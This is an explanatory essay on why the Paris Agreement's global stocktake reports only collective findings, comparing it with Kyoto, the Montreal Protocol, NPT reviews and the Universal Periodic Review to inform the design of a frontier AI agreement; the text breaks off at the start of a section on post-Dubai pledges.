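# Collective or country-by-country findings in global stocktakes, and which would suit an AI agreement

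## What is a collective-only finding?

A collective-only finding describes how all the members of an agreement are doing together and does not show how any one of them is doing. The global stocktake produces such findings under the Paris Agreement, a climate treaty adopted in 2015 under the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC). Every five years, the treaty's members, called parties, review their progress towards holding global warming to well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to stop at 1.5 °C. The UNFCCC's *Compilation of mandates and provisions related to the Global stocktake* (2023) reproduces Article 14 of the treaty, which names this review the "global stocktake" and gives it the task of assessing "collective progress". For example, the parties can declare that the world is off course for 1.5 °C, but the stocktake does not make country-specific findings,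 such as that Norway is off course.

Ministers opened the second global stocktake in Antalya, Turkey, on 18 November 2026, and it ends in 2028, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Deadlock Persists As Countries Launch New 'Climate Reality Check'* (2026). Anyone drafting an agreement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, also has to choose between collective and country-by-country findings. Only a few states host frontier AI development, so a finding about all of them is close to a finding about each.

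### Pledge and review

Under the Paris Agreement's system of pledge and review, each state chooses its own commitment, and the parties then review the commitments internationally. Each party must communicate a new commitment, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), every five years. No formula fixes its size, and parties also choose its form. Some promise an absolute cut in emissions across the whole economy, and others only a limit on emissions. About 90 per cent of parties gave a number for emissions, and the rest listed strategies, policies and plans, according to UNFCCC's *Technical dialogue of the first global stocktake* (2023). Adding up the pledges requires converting them all into tonnes of greenhouse gas, and the vague wording of the early pledges made this difficult, as Peeters (2021) points out in *The global stocktake*, a legal commentary on Article 14.

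The Paris Agreement has two review processes. Under Article 13, each party reports on its emissions and on progress towards its own nationally determined contribution (NDC), and experts review those reports one country at a time. Under Article 14, the parties assess their collective progress.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 14 places duties on individual states. The parties take stock as a body, at their regular conference, so the duty to hold the review is collective. Peeters argues that the article's last paragraph adds an individual duty, because the outcome "shall inform Parties" when they update their pledges, and each government must therefore use it. Lavanya Rajamani, whom she cites, counts Article 14 among the provisions that create obligations for the conference and not for states. The wording of the last paragraph favours Peeters, though the duty she finds there is light.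 Each party draws its own conclusions "in a nationally determined manner", and Article 14 doesn't assign anyone to assess them. However, when parties submit a new NDC, they must explain how the stocktake informed its preparation.

The parties already had some experience with collective reviews. In Cancun in 2010, they agreed to periodically review their long-term goal and the combined effect of their efforts. They held such a review between 2013 and 2015, and the UNFCCC's secretariat credits it with helping to bring about a stronger temperature goal. They held another collective exercise, the Talanoa dialogue, in 2018. Peeters considers the new element of Article 14 to be its standing mechanism for tracking more than 190 countries against a goal written into a treaty.

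### How a stocktake runs

The parties settled the procedure at Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. Their decision, 19/CMA.1 (CMA refers to the conference of the Paris parties), divides the stocktake into three phases.

In the first phase, the secretariat gathers the parties' reports, the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, the UN body that reviews climate research), reports from international organisations and submissions from outside groups. It then writes synthesis reports on emissions, adaptation to a warmer climate, the overall effect of the NDCs, and finance. For the first stocktake, this work began in November 2021, and 137 organisations other than governments sent in material.

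In the next stage, technical assessment, governments and experts discuss the inputs at round tables and workshops run by two co-facilitators, one from a developing and one from a developed country. Harald Winkler and Farhan Akhtar co-facilitated the first assessment. They held three meetings between June 2022 and June 2023 (Winkler and Akhtar, *Key findings from the Technical Dialogue of the first Global Stocktake*, 2023) and wrote up the results themselves.

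In the political phase, ministers consider what the findings imply, and the parties negotiate a decision. Two people wrote the technical report and were responsible for its wording, but the final decision needed the agreement of the governments whose record it described. The second stocktake follows the same sequence, with its technical assessment in 2027 and its conclusion at the climate conference in November 2028, according to Down To Earth (2026).

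### The rule against an individual focus

The rule for collective-only findings comes from paragraph 14 of the Katowice decision, where the parties wrote that the outputs of a stocktake should "have no individual Party focus". They should also offer a "non-policy prescriptive consideration of collective progress", which each party can use as it sees fit when it updates its pledge.

The rule allows the people who write the outputs to add up all the pledges, compare the total with the temperature goal and announce a shortfall. They may also count how many parties have taken a particular step, describe good practices and set out what the world as a whole would need to do. They may not devote a section to India's coal plants, grade the American pledge or prescribe a policy to anyone. At the launch in Antalya, China and India insisted that the second stocktake must not be prescriptive, according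 to Down To Earth.

The wording leaves some leeway. It uses "should", which Rajamani, in a passage that Peeters quotes, classes as recommendatory when it appears in a treaty. "Focus" is also imprecise, and a passing mention of a country might not count as one. The phrase refers to an "individual Party", so read literally it does not cover findings about groups of parties.

The rule also applies only to the stocktake's own output. National reports, which name their countries, are among its inputs, although another paragraph of the same decision has the stocktake consider its sources "at a collective level". The rule does not bind anyone outside the UN process. Peeters thought private organisations might publish informal stocktakes of their own, which could take different approaches and reach different results. A collective-only finding therefore limits what governments jointly and officially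 conclude, but anyone can still look up the facts about each country.

### The first stocktake

Winkler and Akhtar's technical report, published in September 2023, has 17 key findings, none of which names a country. The fourth, the central one on emissions, is that global emissions are out of line with the pathways that would meet the temperature goal and that time to correct this is running out. Together, countries' pledges would leave emissions in 2030 between 20.3 and 23.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent above the level consistent with 1.5 °C. The lower figure assumes that poorer countries receive the support that parts of their pledges depend on.

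When the co-facilitators broke down the collective total, they mostly gave counts without naming parties. They reported that 74 per cent of the 169 parties that had updated their pledges had strengthened them. That means about 44 had not, but the figure doesn't show which ones. They added that "in many cases" governments had set near-term targets out of line with the routes to their own long-term strategies, again without naming the governments.

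UNFCCC's report treats even historical emissions collectively. The world emitted about 2,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019, and the report splits this total by period, with 58 per cent before 1990 and 42 per cent after. A split by emitter would have been at least as informative. The parties disagreed about how much different regions had contributed, and a footnote refers readers to the meeting summaries for that argument.

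The parties adopted their own finding in Dubai on 13 December 2023, as decision 1/CMA.5 (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties*, 2024). In it they stated that they "are not yet collectively on track". They recorded that expected warming had fallen from 4 °C, in some projections made before the treaty, to between 2.1 and 2.8 °C if every party carries out its latest pledge in full. But the pledges would cut global emissions by only about 2 per cent from 2019 to 2030, or 5.3 per cent with all the conditional parts, whereas the 1.5 °C goal requires a cut of 43 per cent.

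The parties commended "the 68 Parties" that had submitted long-term strategies, but did not list them. They also named no one when they asked parties "that have not yet done so" to revisit and strengthen their 2030 targets by the end of 2024, which left each government to decide whether the phrase applied to it. On adaptation, the parties went further than paragraph 14 had required and affirmed that efforts towards the new targets do not form "a basis for comparison between Parties". The only state named in the decision is the host, the United Arab Emirates, in the titles of a framework and a dialogue.

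Two passages fit neither the collective nor the individual description. In the first, the parties noted with concern the gaps "in both mitigation ambition and implementation by developed country Parties" before 2020. The IPCC had indicated that developed countries needed to cut emissions to 25–40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, which they did not do. In the second, the parties noted "with deep regret" that developed countries had missed their joint goal of mobilising 100 billion US dollars a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. Developed countries mobilised 83.3 billion in 2020 and 89.6 billion in 2021.

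These group findings are much sharper than anything in the decision about the parties as a whole. In both cases a number already existed for the group, so the parties could hold the group to it without asking what each member owed. This was convenient but crude, because a developed country that had cut its emissions by 40 per cent by 2020 would share the criticism with one whose emissions had grown. The decision also contains no comparable passage on the emissions of developing countries, some of which are very large emitters.

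### Adequacy and delivery

A review of pledges can assess whether a pledge is large enough, given a shared goal (adequacy), and whether a state does what it pledged (delivery). Climate negotiators call a collective shortfall in adequacy the emissions gap and a collective shortfall in delivery the implementation gap. In 2023 the parties found both, because the pledges were too small and the policies in force at the end of 2020 would not have achieved even those.

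A small example shows the difference between adequacy and delivery. Four states, A, B, C and D, each emit 100 units a year and share the goal of cutting their total by 40 per cent. A pledges to cut 10 units, B 50, C 40 and D 20. The pledges add up to 120 of the 400 units, or 30 per cent, so there is a ten-point shortfall in adequacy even if every state delivers. Every state except B keeps its pledge, and B cuts only 30 units. The actual cuts come to 100 units, or 25 per cent, which adds a five-point shortfall in delivery, due entirely to B. Yet B cut three times as much as A, which kept its pledge in full.

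To call A's pledge inadequate, a reviewer also needs an effort-sharing rule, a formula that divides the collective target among countries. An equal split gives A a cut of 40 units, but a split by wealth or by past emissions might give it 15 or 60. A reviewer doesn't need a formula to judge delivery, because each state is measured against its own pledge, or to judge the adequacy of the total, which only takes subtracting 30 from 40. The contested choice of formula therefore arises only when a reviewer judges whether a single state's pledge is adequate.

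### A scale of specificity

Findings differ in how specifically they identify individual states. The table lists types of finding from least to most specific. The examples all use the same four states, of which A and B are the richer two.

| Form of finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Global total | The four states pledged a cut of 30 per cent and made one of 25, against a goal of 40. |
| Anonymous distribution | Three of the four states kept their pledges. |
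| Finding on a group | The two richer states pledged a joint cut of 30 per cent and made one of 20. |
| Named fact | B pledged a cut of 50 per cent and made one of 30. |
| Named peer review | Experts from the other states question B's government and publish a report on why B fell short and what it could change. |
| Score or rank | B comes last of the four on delivery. |
| Listing with consequences | B goes on a list of defaulters, and the other three restrict trade with it until it comes off. |

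Global totals and anonymous distributions are collective-only findings. Any finding that names a country is country-specific. Findings about a group of countries fall in between, and the smaller the group, the closer they come to naming a country. The Dubai decision states all its shortfalls as global totals, anonymous distributions or group findings. The expert reviews under Article 13 do name countries, but they cover what a party has done about its own pledge, so they concern delivery.

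The findings in the table are ordered by how specific they are, but a more specific finding doesn't necessarily put more pressure on a government. A polite peer review could well trouble ministers less than a single figure that newspapers pick up. A more specific finding isn't necessarily fairer, either. B ranks last on delivery, second on the size of its actual cut and first on the size of its pledge, so the choice of measure largely determines the ranking. The group finding is also unfair to A, which kept its promise but shares the blame for B's shortfall.

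## Why did governments keep individual countries out of the Paris stocktake?

In 2018 the parties adopted the rule against focusing on individual countries, but governments had been avoiding official verdicts on one another's climate pledges since at least 2009. Three reasons each partly explain the rule. Governments wanted to keep control of pledges they had chosen themselves, they had no agreed formula for what each country owed, and any government could block a text that criticised it.

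### Review without judgement, 2009 to 2014

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the climate treaty before Paris, set emissions targets only for developed countries. At Copenhagen in December 2009, large developing countries were ready to announce actions of their own. The United States wanted other governments to be able to check those actions, but China resisted outside verification. In the Copenhagen Accord, leaders settled on "international consultations and analysis" of developing countries' reports, under guidelines that would respect national sovereignty.

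A year later, in Cancun, the parties to the climate convention made this a formal decision. Experts would analyse each developing country's report in a manner "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty", and would not discuss whether its policies were appropriate. The same decision also set up the collective review of the parties' long-term goal. Cancun therefore already had the division that Paris later adopted, in which reviewers could examine countries individually but judge them only as a group.

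In 2013, the parties invited one another to prepare pledges for the planned Paris treaty. The European Union and small island states, among others, wanted those pledges assessed during 2015, while there was still time to raise the weak ones. China, India and other members of the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group, opposed this, and the Lima conference of December 2014 dropped the assessment. Instead, it asked the secretariat to report the aggregate effect of the pledges that arrived by 1 October 2015. Each party could also explain why it considered its own pledge fair and ambitious. The *"Equity Working Group" submission to the Global Stocktake* (2022), from EcoEquity, a group that campaigns for fairness in climate policy, says governments could not agree on "even a vague and toothless assessment of individual national pledges".

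Even the collective figure was sensitive. The lawyer Harro van Asselt, whom Peeters cites, pointed out that the secretariat's synthesis did not estimate the temperature the pledges would lead to by the end of the century. The head of the secretariat gave an estimate in a press release, using information from outside the UN process.

### Who wanted what

In Paris, governments argued more about the word "equity" than about the word "collective". Article 14 requires the parties to assess their progress "in the light of equity". EcoEquity's *The Equity Landscape (and the Global Stocktake)* (2022) credits the African Group and the like-minded countries with winning that phrase from the rich countries. The negotiating drafts fit this account. On 9 December 2015, three days before the conference adopted the treaty, "and equity" was still in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. A day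 later it was in the text. In *Ensuring an Operational Equity-Based Global Stocktake under the Paris Agreement* (2019), Al-Zahrani, Chai and colleagues recall that developed countries wanted the word either out of the treaty or in its preamble. Al-Zahrani, Chai and their colleagues were negotiators for developing countries, writing in a personal capacity. One of them, Harald Winkler, later co-facilitated the first stocktake.

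Talks on the detailed rules began in 2016. Down To Earth reported that at that year's climate conference in Marrakech, Iran, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, asked for a process that the parties would largely run and that would put no extra burden on them. China wanted to settle what "collective progress" meant, and how the stocktake would connect to the reviews of national reports, before discussing procedure. The European Union stressed that the outcome should lead governments to raise their targets, and wanted the inputs to include scientific literature. Mali, for the African countries, called for a balance between emissions, adaptation and finance. Grenada and the Marshall Islands asked who would conduct the stocktake and how anyone would judge whether countries' adaptation plans were sufficient. No government in this account asked outright for a ban on naming parties,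 though China's and Iran's requests suggested support for one.

Over the next two years, developing countries focused on equity. India pressed for it at talks in Bonn, where Down To Earth reported that developed and developing countries disagreed about what the word meant. South Africa argued in a 2017 submission that governments would do more if they believed others were doing their share, and that "we need to explain to each other how our efforts are fair". At Katowice the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted equity considered in every phase of the stocktake.

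These countries asked for both a fairness test and a collective review, which seem to conflict. Al-Zahrani and colleagues reconcile the two by treating developed and developing countries differently. They argue that a collective assessment should consider historical emissions, most of which came from developed countries, and whether those countries had kept their promise to take the lead. They also argue that reviewers should not hold developing countries to the same standards. On this reading, a collective review protects each developing country from criticism but still allows criticism of developed countries as a group. The Dubai decision roughly follows this pattern.

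In mid-October 2018 the draft rules still contained "many options and sub-options", according to the officials chairing the talks. About two months later, the parties agreed on a text that included equity in the review's inputs and conduct but said its outputs should not focus on individual countries. Developing countries had secured the reference to equity, and developed countries had avoided a formula that could have turned equity into specific obligations.

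### Sovereignty over self-chosen pledges

If an international body could call a government's self-chosen pledge too small, the pledge would no longer be entirely a national choice, and some governments might respond by promising less or staying out. (The next section covers whether leaving out names did widen participation.) China and India's concern in Antalya that the second stocktake should not be prescriptive follows the same tradition as the Cancun wording.

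However, sovereignty can't explain the whole rule, because the same governments accepted country-by-country reviews under Article 13. The treaty requires those reviews to be non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of sovereignty, but they do name the country. Governments were therefore willing to be named in an official document, but not to have others decide whether their pledges were good enough.

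Governments did agree to judge themselves, since each party has to explain why its pledge is fair and ambitious. Alexander Zahar (2019), in *Collective Obligation and Individual Ambition in the Paris Agreement*, collected examples from national reports. New Zealand reasoned that cutting emissions probably costs it more than it costs other developed countries, and that all its targets "are therefore ambitious". Zahar found no meaningful comparison between states in such statements. He also cites a survey by Winkler and others of the fairness arguments in countries' pledges. The survey counted 101 "small shares" of global emissions, which together made up almost a quarter of the world total. Each country's share may well be small, but someone who read only the separate claims would not see how much they add up to.

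### No formula for a fair share

Between 2016 and 2018, governments suggested several indicators of equity for the stocktake: emissions per person, historical emissions, ability to pay, and the reasons parties gave in their own pledges. Al-Zahrani and colleagues report that none gained a consensus. They observe that countries will not readily accept an indicator that ignores their concerns. Every indicator on the list would have ignored some country's concerns, because the choice of effort-sharing rule changes which countries look worst. *Addressing equity in the global stocktake* (2023), a study for the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), sets out several rival concepts of equity and warns that applying only one may not be enough.

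In 2014 the lawyer Christina Voigt wrote that the success of the negotiations would depend partly on a common understanding of how to share the effort. Zahar, who quotes her, points out that governments reached agreement without one, both in Paris and in the 2018 rules. This was possible partly because a collective review doesn't require governments to agree on each country's share.

The lack of an agreed formula is the strongest justification for part of the rule. Without one, an official statement that India's or Canada's pledge is inadequate would rest on a principle the parties had failed to agree on. But the rule also excludes findings that need no formula, such as a list of the parties that had not strengthened their pledges by 2023.

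### A named state can block the text

The climate conference has never agreed on voting rules, so it decides by consensus, meaning that a decision passes if no party formally objects. A government named in a draft can therefore refuse to let the rest through unless the passage about it is removed. The consensus on the stocktake's rules also extended beyond the countries committed to the Paris Agreement. Peeters notes that members of the climate convention that had not joined the agreement, such as Iran, had a say in preparing the rules, as did the United States, which had announced that it would leave.

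Governments had already used this power over scientific text. In April 2014 they met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on cutting emissions. Scientists write these reports, but governments approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The draft contained figures showing emissions for the World Bank's four income groups of countries, from low to high. Several governments objected, and the figures came out of the summary. They stayed in the longer technical summary and the underlying chapters, which governments do not approve line by line.

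The deleted figures caused difficulty because of how they grouped countries, even though they named no country and passed no judgement. The climate convention sorts countries into developed and developing, and many negotiators for developing countries relied on that division. Income groups cut across it and drew attention to upper-middle-income countries, including China, whose emissions had grown fastest. The Paris talks were a year and a half away, and a new grouping in an official summary could have become a basis for sharing out the work. Governments may therefore also block findings about groups of countries if they haven't accepted the grouping.

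Reviews of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) show how singling out a country can block agreement. The treaty's 191 parties meet about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The 2022 conference ended without one after Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

The 2026 conference, held in New York from late April to 22 May, also failed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, named paragraph 15 of the last draft as "a very important reason". It contained the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The treaty already forbids this to every party without nuclear weapons, so the words singled Iran out without adding any obligation. According to diplomats who spoke anonymously, the United States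 insisted on keeping the reference. Iran refused it, and also objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet saw that there was no consensus and never put the document forward for adoption.

By then the drafters had already taken out other names. The final version no longer mentioned North Korea's nuclear programme or the safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and took no part in the conference, so it had no veto, but a state can evidently be kept out of a text by a friendly government that is taking part.

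The dispute over Iran also blocked unrelated material. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Russia and China opposed this, and the proposal failed. The draft would also have set up structured discussions at the next conference about the nuclear-weapon states' own reports.

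These cases are evidence that naming countries can make agreement harder when decisions require consensus, but they don't show that leaving out names would have produced agreement. The 2015 conference failed because the United States rejected a proposed meeting on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2026 Viet spoke of difficulties with more than one section. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the nuclear powers' resistance to serious talk about disarmament as well as the war with Iran. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five recognised nuclear-weapon states working together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Those passages referred to "nuclear-weapon States" without naming them, but the group has only five members, so each could see what it would be expected to do.

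The argument from consensus works well for the final decision, which ministers negotiate. If they had to agree on a paragraph about each large emitter, every government would have a reason to strike out its own and make its rivals' harsher. The argument works less well for the technical report, whose wording no government had to approve. Yet the parties applied the rule against singling out countries to all the outputs. Perhaps they feared that a finding about a named country in the technical report would resurface in the negotiations, or they may not have wanted to see such findings at all.

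Consensus doesn't remove every criticism. Developed countries could have blocked the Dubai passages on their missed emissions cuts and missed finance goal, but didn't. Blocking criticism has drawbacks for the countries that do it, especially when the shortfall is already public and the criticism falls on a long-established group.

### Zahar's objection

Zahar's main objection is that the parties gave the stocktake a task that a purely collective review cannot carry out. Article 14 requires them to assess progress "in the light of equity", which is, in his phrase, a "non-collective notion" because it concerns how a burden is divided. A reviewer has to look at individual states to judge whether the division is fair, since the total doesn't show how much each one cut. The four imaginary states of the previous section cut 100 units between them, and the total would be the same if B, one of the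 richer two, had cut all 100, or if the two poorer states had.

In a second 2019 article, which Peeters quotes, he concludes from this that the rules permit an assessment of individual states' progress to take up "a substantial part of the stocktaking process", whatever the negotiators intended, and exclude it only from the formal reporting of the outputs. In his article on collective obligation, he considers this looseness useful because the Paris Agreement has no process for dividing the global burden into national commitments, and he thinks the stocktake could help to supply one.

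The rule that the information must be considered "at a collective level" counts against his view. Peeters takes it as a sign that the parties wanted to avoid individual assessments, but she too doubts that they can consider the information collectively without mentioning data on specific countries. Zahar finds the same provision obscure as it applies to the parties' statements on fairness. He cannot see how anyone would add up statements about ambition when the parties have neither defined ambition nor quantified it.

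One reply is that equity enters the stocktake by other routes. *Starting to put equity into practice in the global stocktake*, a journal article, counts seven explicit references to equity or fairness in the Paris rules and one implicit one. Equity enters through voluntary submissions, the IPCC's reports and the fairness statements in countries' pledges, and experts consider it during the technical assessment. This answers the charge that the stocktake ignores equity, but it does not explain how anyone could reach a finding on equity between countries and then report it collectively. The co-facilitators' choice to split historical emissions by period rather than by region is the kind of evasion one would expect if Zahar is right.

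A second reply leaves the judgement to each government. The Umweltbundesamt study proposes that the parties assess progress collectively, then address equity in their new pledges, with each party making a convincing case that its own is fair and ambitious. This respects the treaty's wording, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment in which New Zealand concluded that all its targets were ambitious.

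The most promising compromise comes from the working group of equity specialists whose submission EcoEquity published. They accept that the outputs must be collective, and want the stocktake to develop a shared understanding of the principles and benchmarks for judging individual pledges. The official text would name no country, but readers could use the benchmarks to judge each country's pledge themselves. This responds to Zahar's point without asking ministers to criticise each other by name. The proposal's weakness is that agreeing on benchmarks is close to agreeing on an effort-sharing rule, which governments had just failed to do.

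Zahar also slightly overstates his case. Al-Zahrani and colleagues list several meanings of equity that governments and academics raised during the talks, including fairness between generations and fairness of procedure. A reviewer can assess both of these without comparing countries. In ECO's *Let it shine*, climate campaigners insisted that Article 14 refers to equity between countries. Zahar's objection to global totals holds for that meaning. It is weaker against findings on groups of countries, which are less detailed than country-by-country findings but still show how a burden is divided.

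### The same preference in Belém

Governments have not become more willing to be compared. Before the Dubai conference, a submission by Saudi Arabia for the Like-Minded Developing Countries (2023) based the scope of the first stocktake's outcome on the words "collective progress" in Article 14. In November 2025, the parties adopted adaptation indicators in Belém, Brazil, covering matters such as water stress and the resilience of infrastructure.

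The parties limited how these indicators can be used. UNFCCC's record of the decision describes them as voluntary and not intended for comparing parties. It also calls them "non-punitive" and "respectful of national sovereignty", repeating the formula used at Cancun fifteen years earlier. The indicators "shall not create" new obligations for developing countries or "benchmarks or evaluation criteria", and they may not establish standard global methods or any compliance framework. The equity specialists had hoped for shared benchmarks, but the parties explicitly ruled them out for adaptation.

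Part of the explanation is specific to adaptation, which has no equivalent of the temperature goal and depends heavily on local conditions. Another part is that a poor country might reasonably fear losing funding if it scored badly, and might express that fear as a concern about sovereignty. The parties also agreed that nobody may use the indicators "under any circumstances" as a condition for developing countries' access to climate funds.

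The indicators will still feed into the second stocktake. The parties invited governments to use them in their national reports and asked technical bodies to improve the underlying data and methods by November 2027. They also asked the secretariat to analyse ways of aggregating the results. Readers of these reports may be able to compare countries that chose to use the same indicators, though the parties have agreed not to make such comparisons themselves.

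## What has leaving names out achieved, and what has it cost?

The argument for collective-only findings is that a government that expects no official criticism has less reason to stay out of a treaty or leave it, and a climate treaty needs the large emitters inside. The argument against them is that a review no government fears will change little. Both claims are hard to test because the Paris Agreement promised states a collective review at the same time as it let them choose their own targets, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

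### Wide or deep

Treaties often have to trade the number of members against how much each member must do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained part of this problem in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states may keep most of their treaties because the treaties ask for little. They were replying to scholars who had concluded from this record of compliance that enforcement hardly matters. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties.

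In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett applied similar reasoning to treaty membership. A simplified version of his model has ten identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 2.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten. If all ten cut, each ends up with 10 minus 2.5, or 7.5. But if the others keep cutting, a country that leaves saves 2.5 and loses only the 1 it gained from its own cut.

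The remaining members will keep cutting as long as their joint benefit from each cut exceeds its cost, which takes at least three members. Countries therefore keep leaving until three are left. Those three stay, because if one left, the other two would stop cutting. Each of the three gains 0.5, while the seven outsiders gain 3 each without cutting.

If a cut costs 9.5 instead, cutting is worthwhile only when all ten members do it. All ten stay, but each gains only 0.5. Barrett finds more generally that treaties of this kind keep many members only when cooperation offers small gains over acting alone.

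Naming countries makes falling short more politically damaging. Whether that drives countries out of the agreement depends partly on whom the reviewers name. If they name only members, a government that expects to miss its target can avoid embarrassment by leaving or by promising less. Leaving doesn't spare it the embarrassment if the reviewers also name countries outside the agreement.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual Emissions Gap Report, separate from the stocktake, that also covers countries outside the Paris Agreement. The American government asked UNEP to remove data about the United States from the 2025 edition, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The request came after the formal comment period had ended, and UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, called it "obviously impossible". The United States was about to leave the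 Paris Agreement, but its government apparently still cared what the report contained.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol gave 37 industrialised countries and the European Community their own emissions targets for 2008 to 2012. Its compliance committee could find a named country in breach. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, and lost the right to sell emissions credits.

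The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it and promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, because complying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on credits. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended, so the committee never ruled on Canada's missed target.

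Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took full part in the protocol had complied, nine of them only by buying credits. Downs and his colleagues distrusted high compliance rates like this one. Emissions in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed with its economies in the 1990s, before the protocol could have had any effect, and the countries most likely to fail had stayed out or left. Japan, Russia and New Zealand then declined targets for the second period.

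Kyoto's overall membership remained almost universal throughout, because developing countries could belong without having a target. It was participation in the targets that shrank.

Almost every state has made a pledge under the Paris Agreement. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) covers pledges representing 195 parties. Iran, Libya and Yemen signed the agreement but did not ratify it. The United States, the only state to have joined and then withdrawn, left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. At Belém in 2025, the remaining parties expressed hope that the agreement would "once again enjoy near universality", according to UNFCCC.

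The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and no global stocktake had criticised it before either departure. The first stocktake had not begun when it first left, and the Dubai decision did not name it. President Trump's stated objections in 2017 were to the economic burden and to what he saw as lenient treatment of China and India, and a ban on naming countries addresses neither. The ban may still have reassured other governments, but it could not keep the United States, whose departure mattered most, in the agreement.

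### Two changes at once

Between Kyoto and Paris, governments replaced negotiated targets with self-chosen ones, dropped the penalties, extended pledges to developing countries and made the main review collective. Any of these changes could explain why participation rose.

The timing suggests that the ban on naming countries did little to persuade governments to join the Paris Agreement. The agreement entered into force in November 2016, and more than 180 parties had joined by December 2018, when the Katowice conference adopted the rule against an individual focus. But Article 14 already referred to "collective progress", so those governments could reasonably have expected a collective review when they joined.

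Self-chosen pledges are a simpler explanation for why countries joined the Paris Agreement. Canada could not meet its Kyoto target at a price it was willing to pay, but it could join the Paris Agreement with a target it had set itself. Negotiators also deliberately kept the targets from being legally binding, which let President Obama join without asking the Senate. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries.

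The Paris Agreement gives some evidence that states will accept being named. By 1 June 2026, 133 parties had submitted reports for the country-by-country reviews under Article 13, and experts had reviewed 82 of them, according to UNFCCC's *Progress made in implementing the outcomes of the global stocktake* (2026). But these reviews cover only whether each country is delivering on its commitments. Nobody has tested whether governments would stay in an agreement that also judged, country by country, whether those commitments were adequate.

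Being named could also make governments promise less. In the earlier example of four states, B pledged the most, missed its target and still cut three times as much as A. If reviewers name states only for missing their own pledges, B's safest response is to lower its next pledge to 30. The treaty would keep its members but commit them to less. Collective-only findings avoid this problem, but they also leave A free to keep its small pledge.

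### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has 198 parties, more than the Paris Agreement. Its members regularly name each other for non-compliance. A committee of ten parties examines cases and recommends a response. The full meeting of the parties then adopts a decision with the country's name in its title. These decisions have covered Russia, Ukraine, Libya and Kazakhstan, among others.

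Russia's case was the hardest. In 1995 its government admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals. The parties adopted a decision that named Russia, restricted its exports of the substances and supported international funding to help it comply. Russia objected, and the meeting recorded its objection. Russia stayed in the treaty and closed its CFC production in 2000, with money from individual donor countries and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund.

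The protocol gave countries good reasons to stay. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that left would lose suppliers and customers. Since 1990 a dedicated fund has spent more than 4 billion US dollars on developing countries' extra costs, and those countries also received later deadlines. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that once enough countries had joined, the trade restrictions made the rest better off inside than outside.

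The parties had also agreed on phase-out schedules, so the committee only has to compare a country's reported figures with its schedule. It doesn't have to decide what a fair share is, which climate negotiators haven't settled. The Montreal Protocol therefore shows that a treaty can name members without losing them when leaving is expensive and the standard is settled. Naming could still do harm in the Paris Agreement, which has no trade restrictions on outsiders and no agreed shares.

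### The Universal Periodic Review

Since 2008, the UN Human Rights Council has reviewed the human rights record of every UN member about every five years. The reviewers work from a report by the government, a compilation of UN findings and a summary of submissions from outside groups. Other governments question the state and make recommendations in a session of three and a half hours. The state then declares which recommendations it supports and which it merely "notes".

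The written outcome names the state under review and the governments that made each recommendation. It also includes a standard statement that the recommendations reflect the position of those governments and not of the group as a whole. Governments therefore do not have to agree on a joint verdict, which avoids the difficulty that consensus causes in the climate talks.

Almost every state has attended its review. Israel missed its session in January 2013 but attended that October, after the Council set a new date and urged it to resume cooperation. The United States stayed away in November 2025, having ended its participation in the Council's work that February. Press reports described this as only the second absence in more than 500 reviews, and the Council reportedly postponed the American review to 2026.

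Attendance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Universal Periodic Review covers and names every UN member, and a state cannot formally withdraw from it without leaving the UN. The review also requires little of governments. They can note every awkward recommendation without accepting it, and friendly governments can fill the session with praise. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018) found that governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but also more likely to accept criticism from them. How much a review requires of states seems to matter more for attendance than whether it names them.

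### How governments used the first stocktake

If collective-only findings have a drawback, it should appear in the pledges (NDCs) that followed the 2023 Dubai decision, most of which set targets for 2035.

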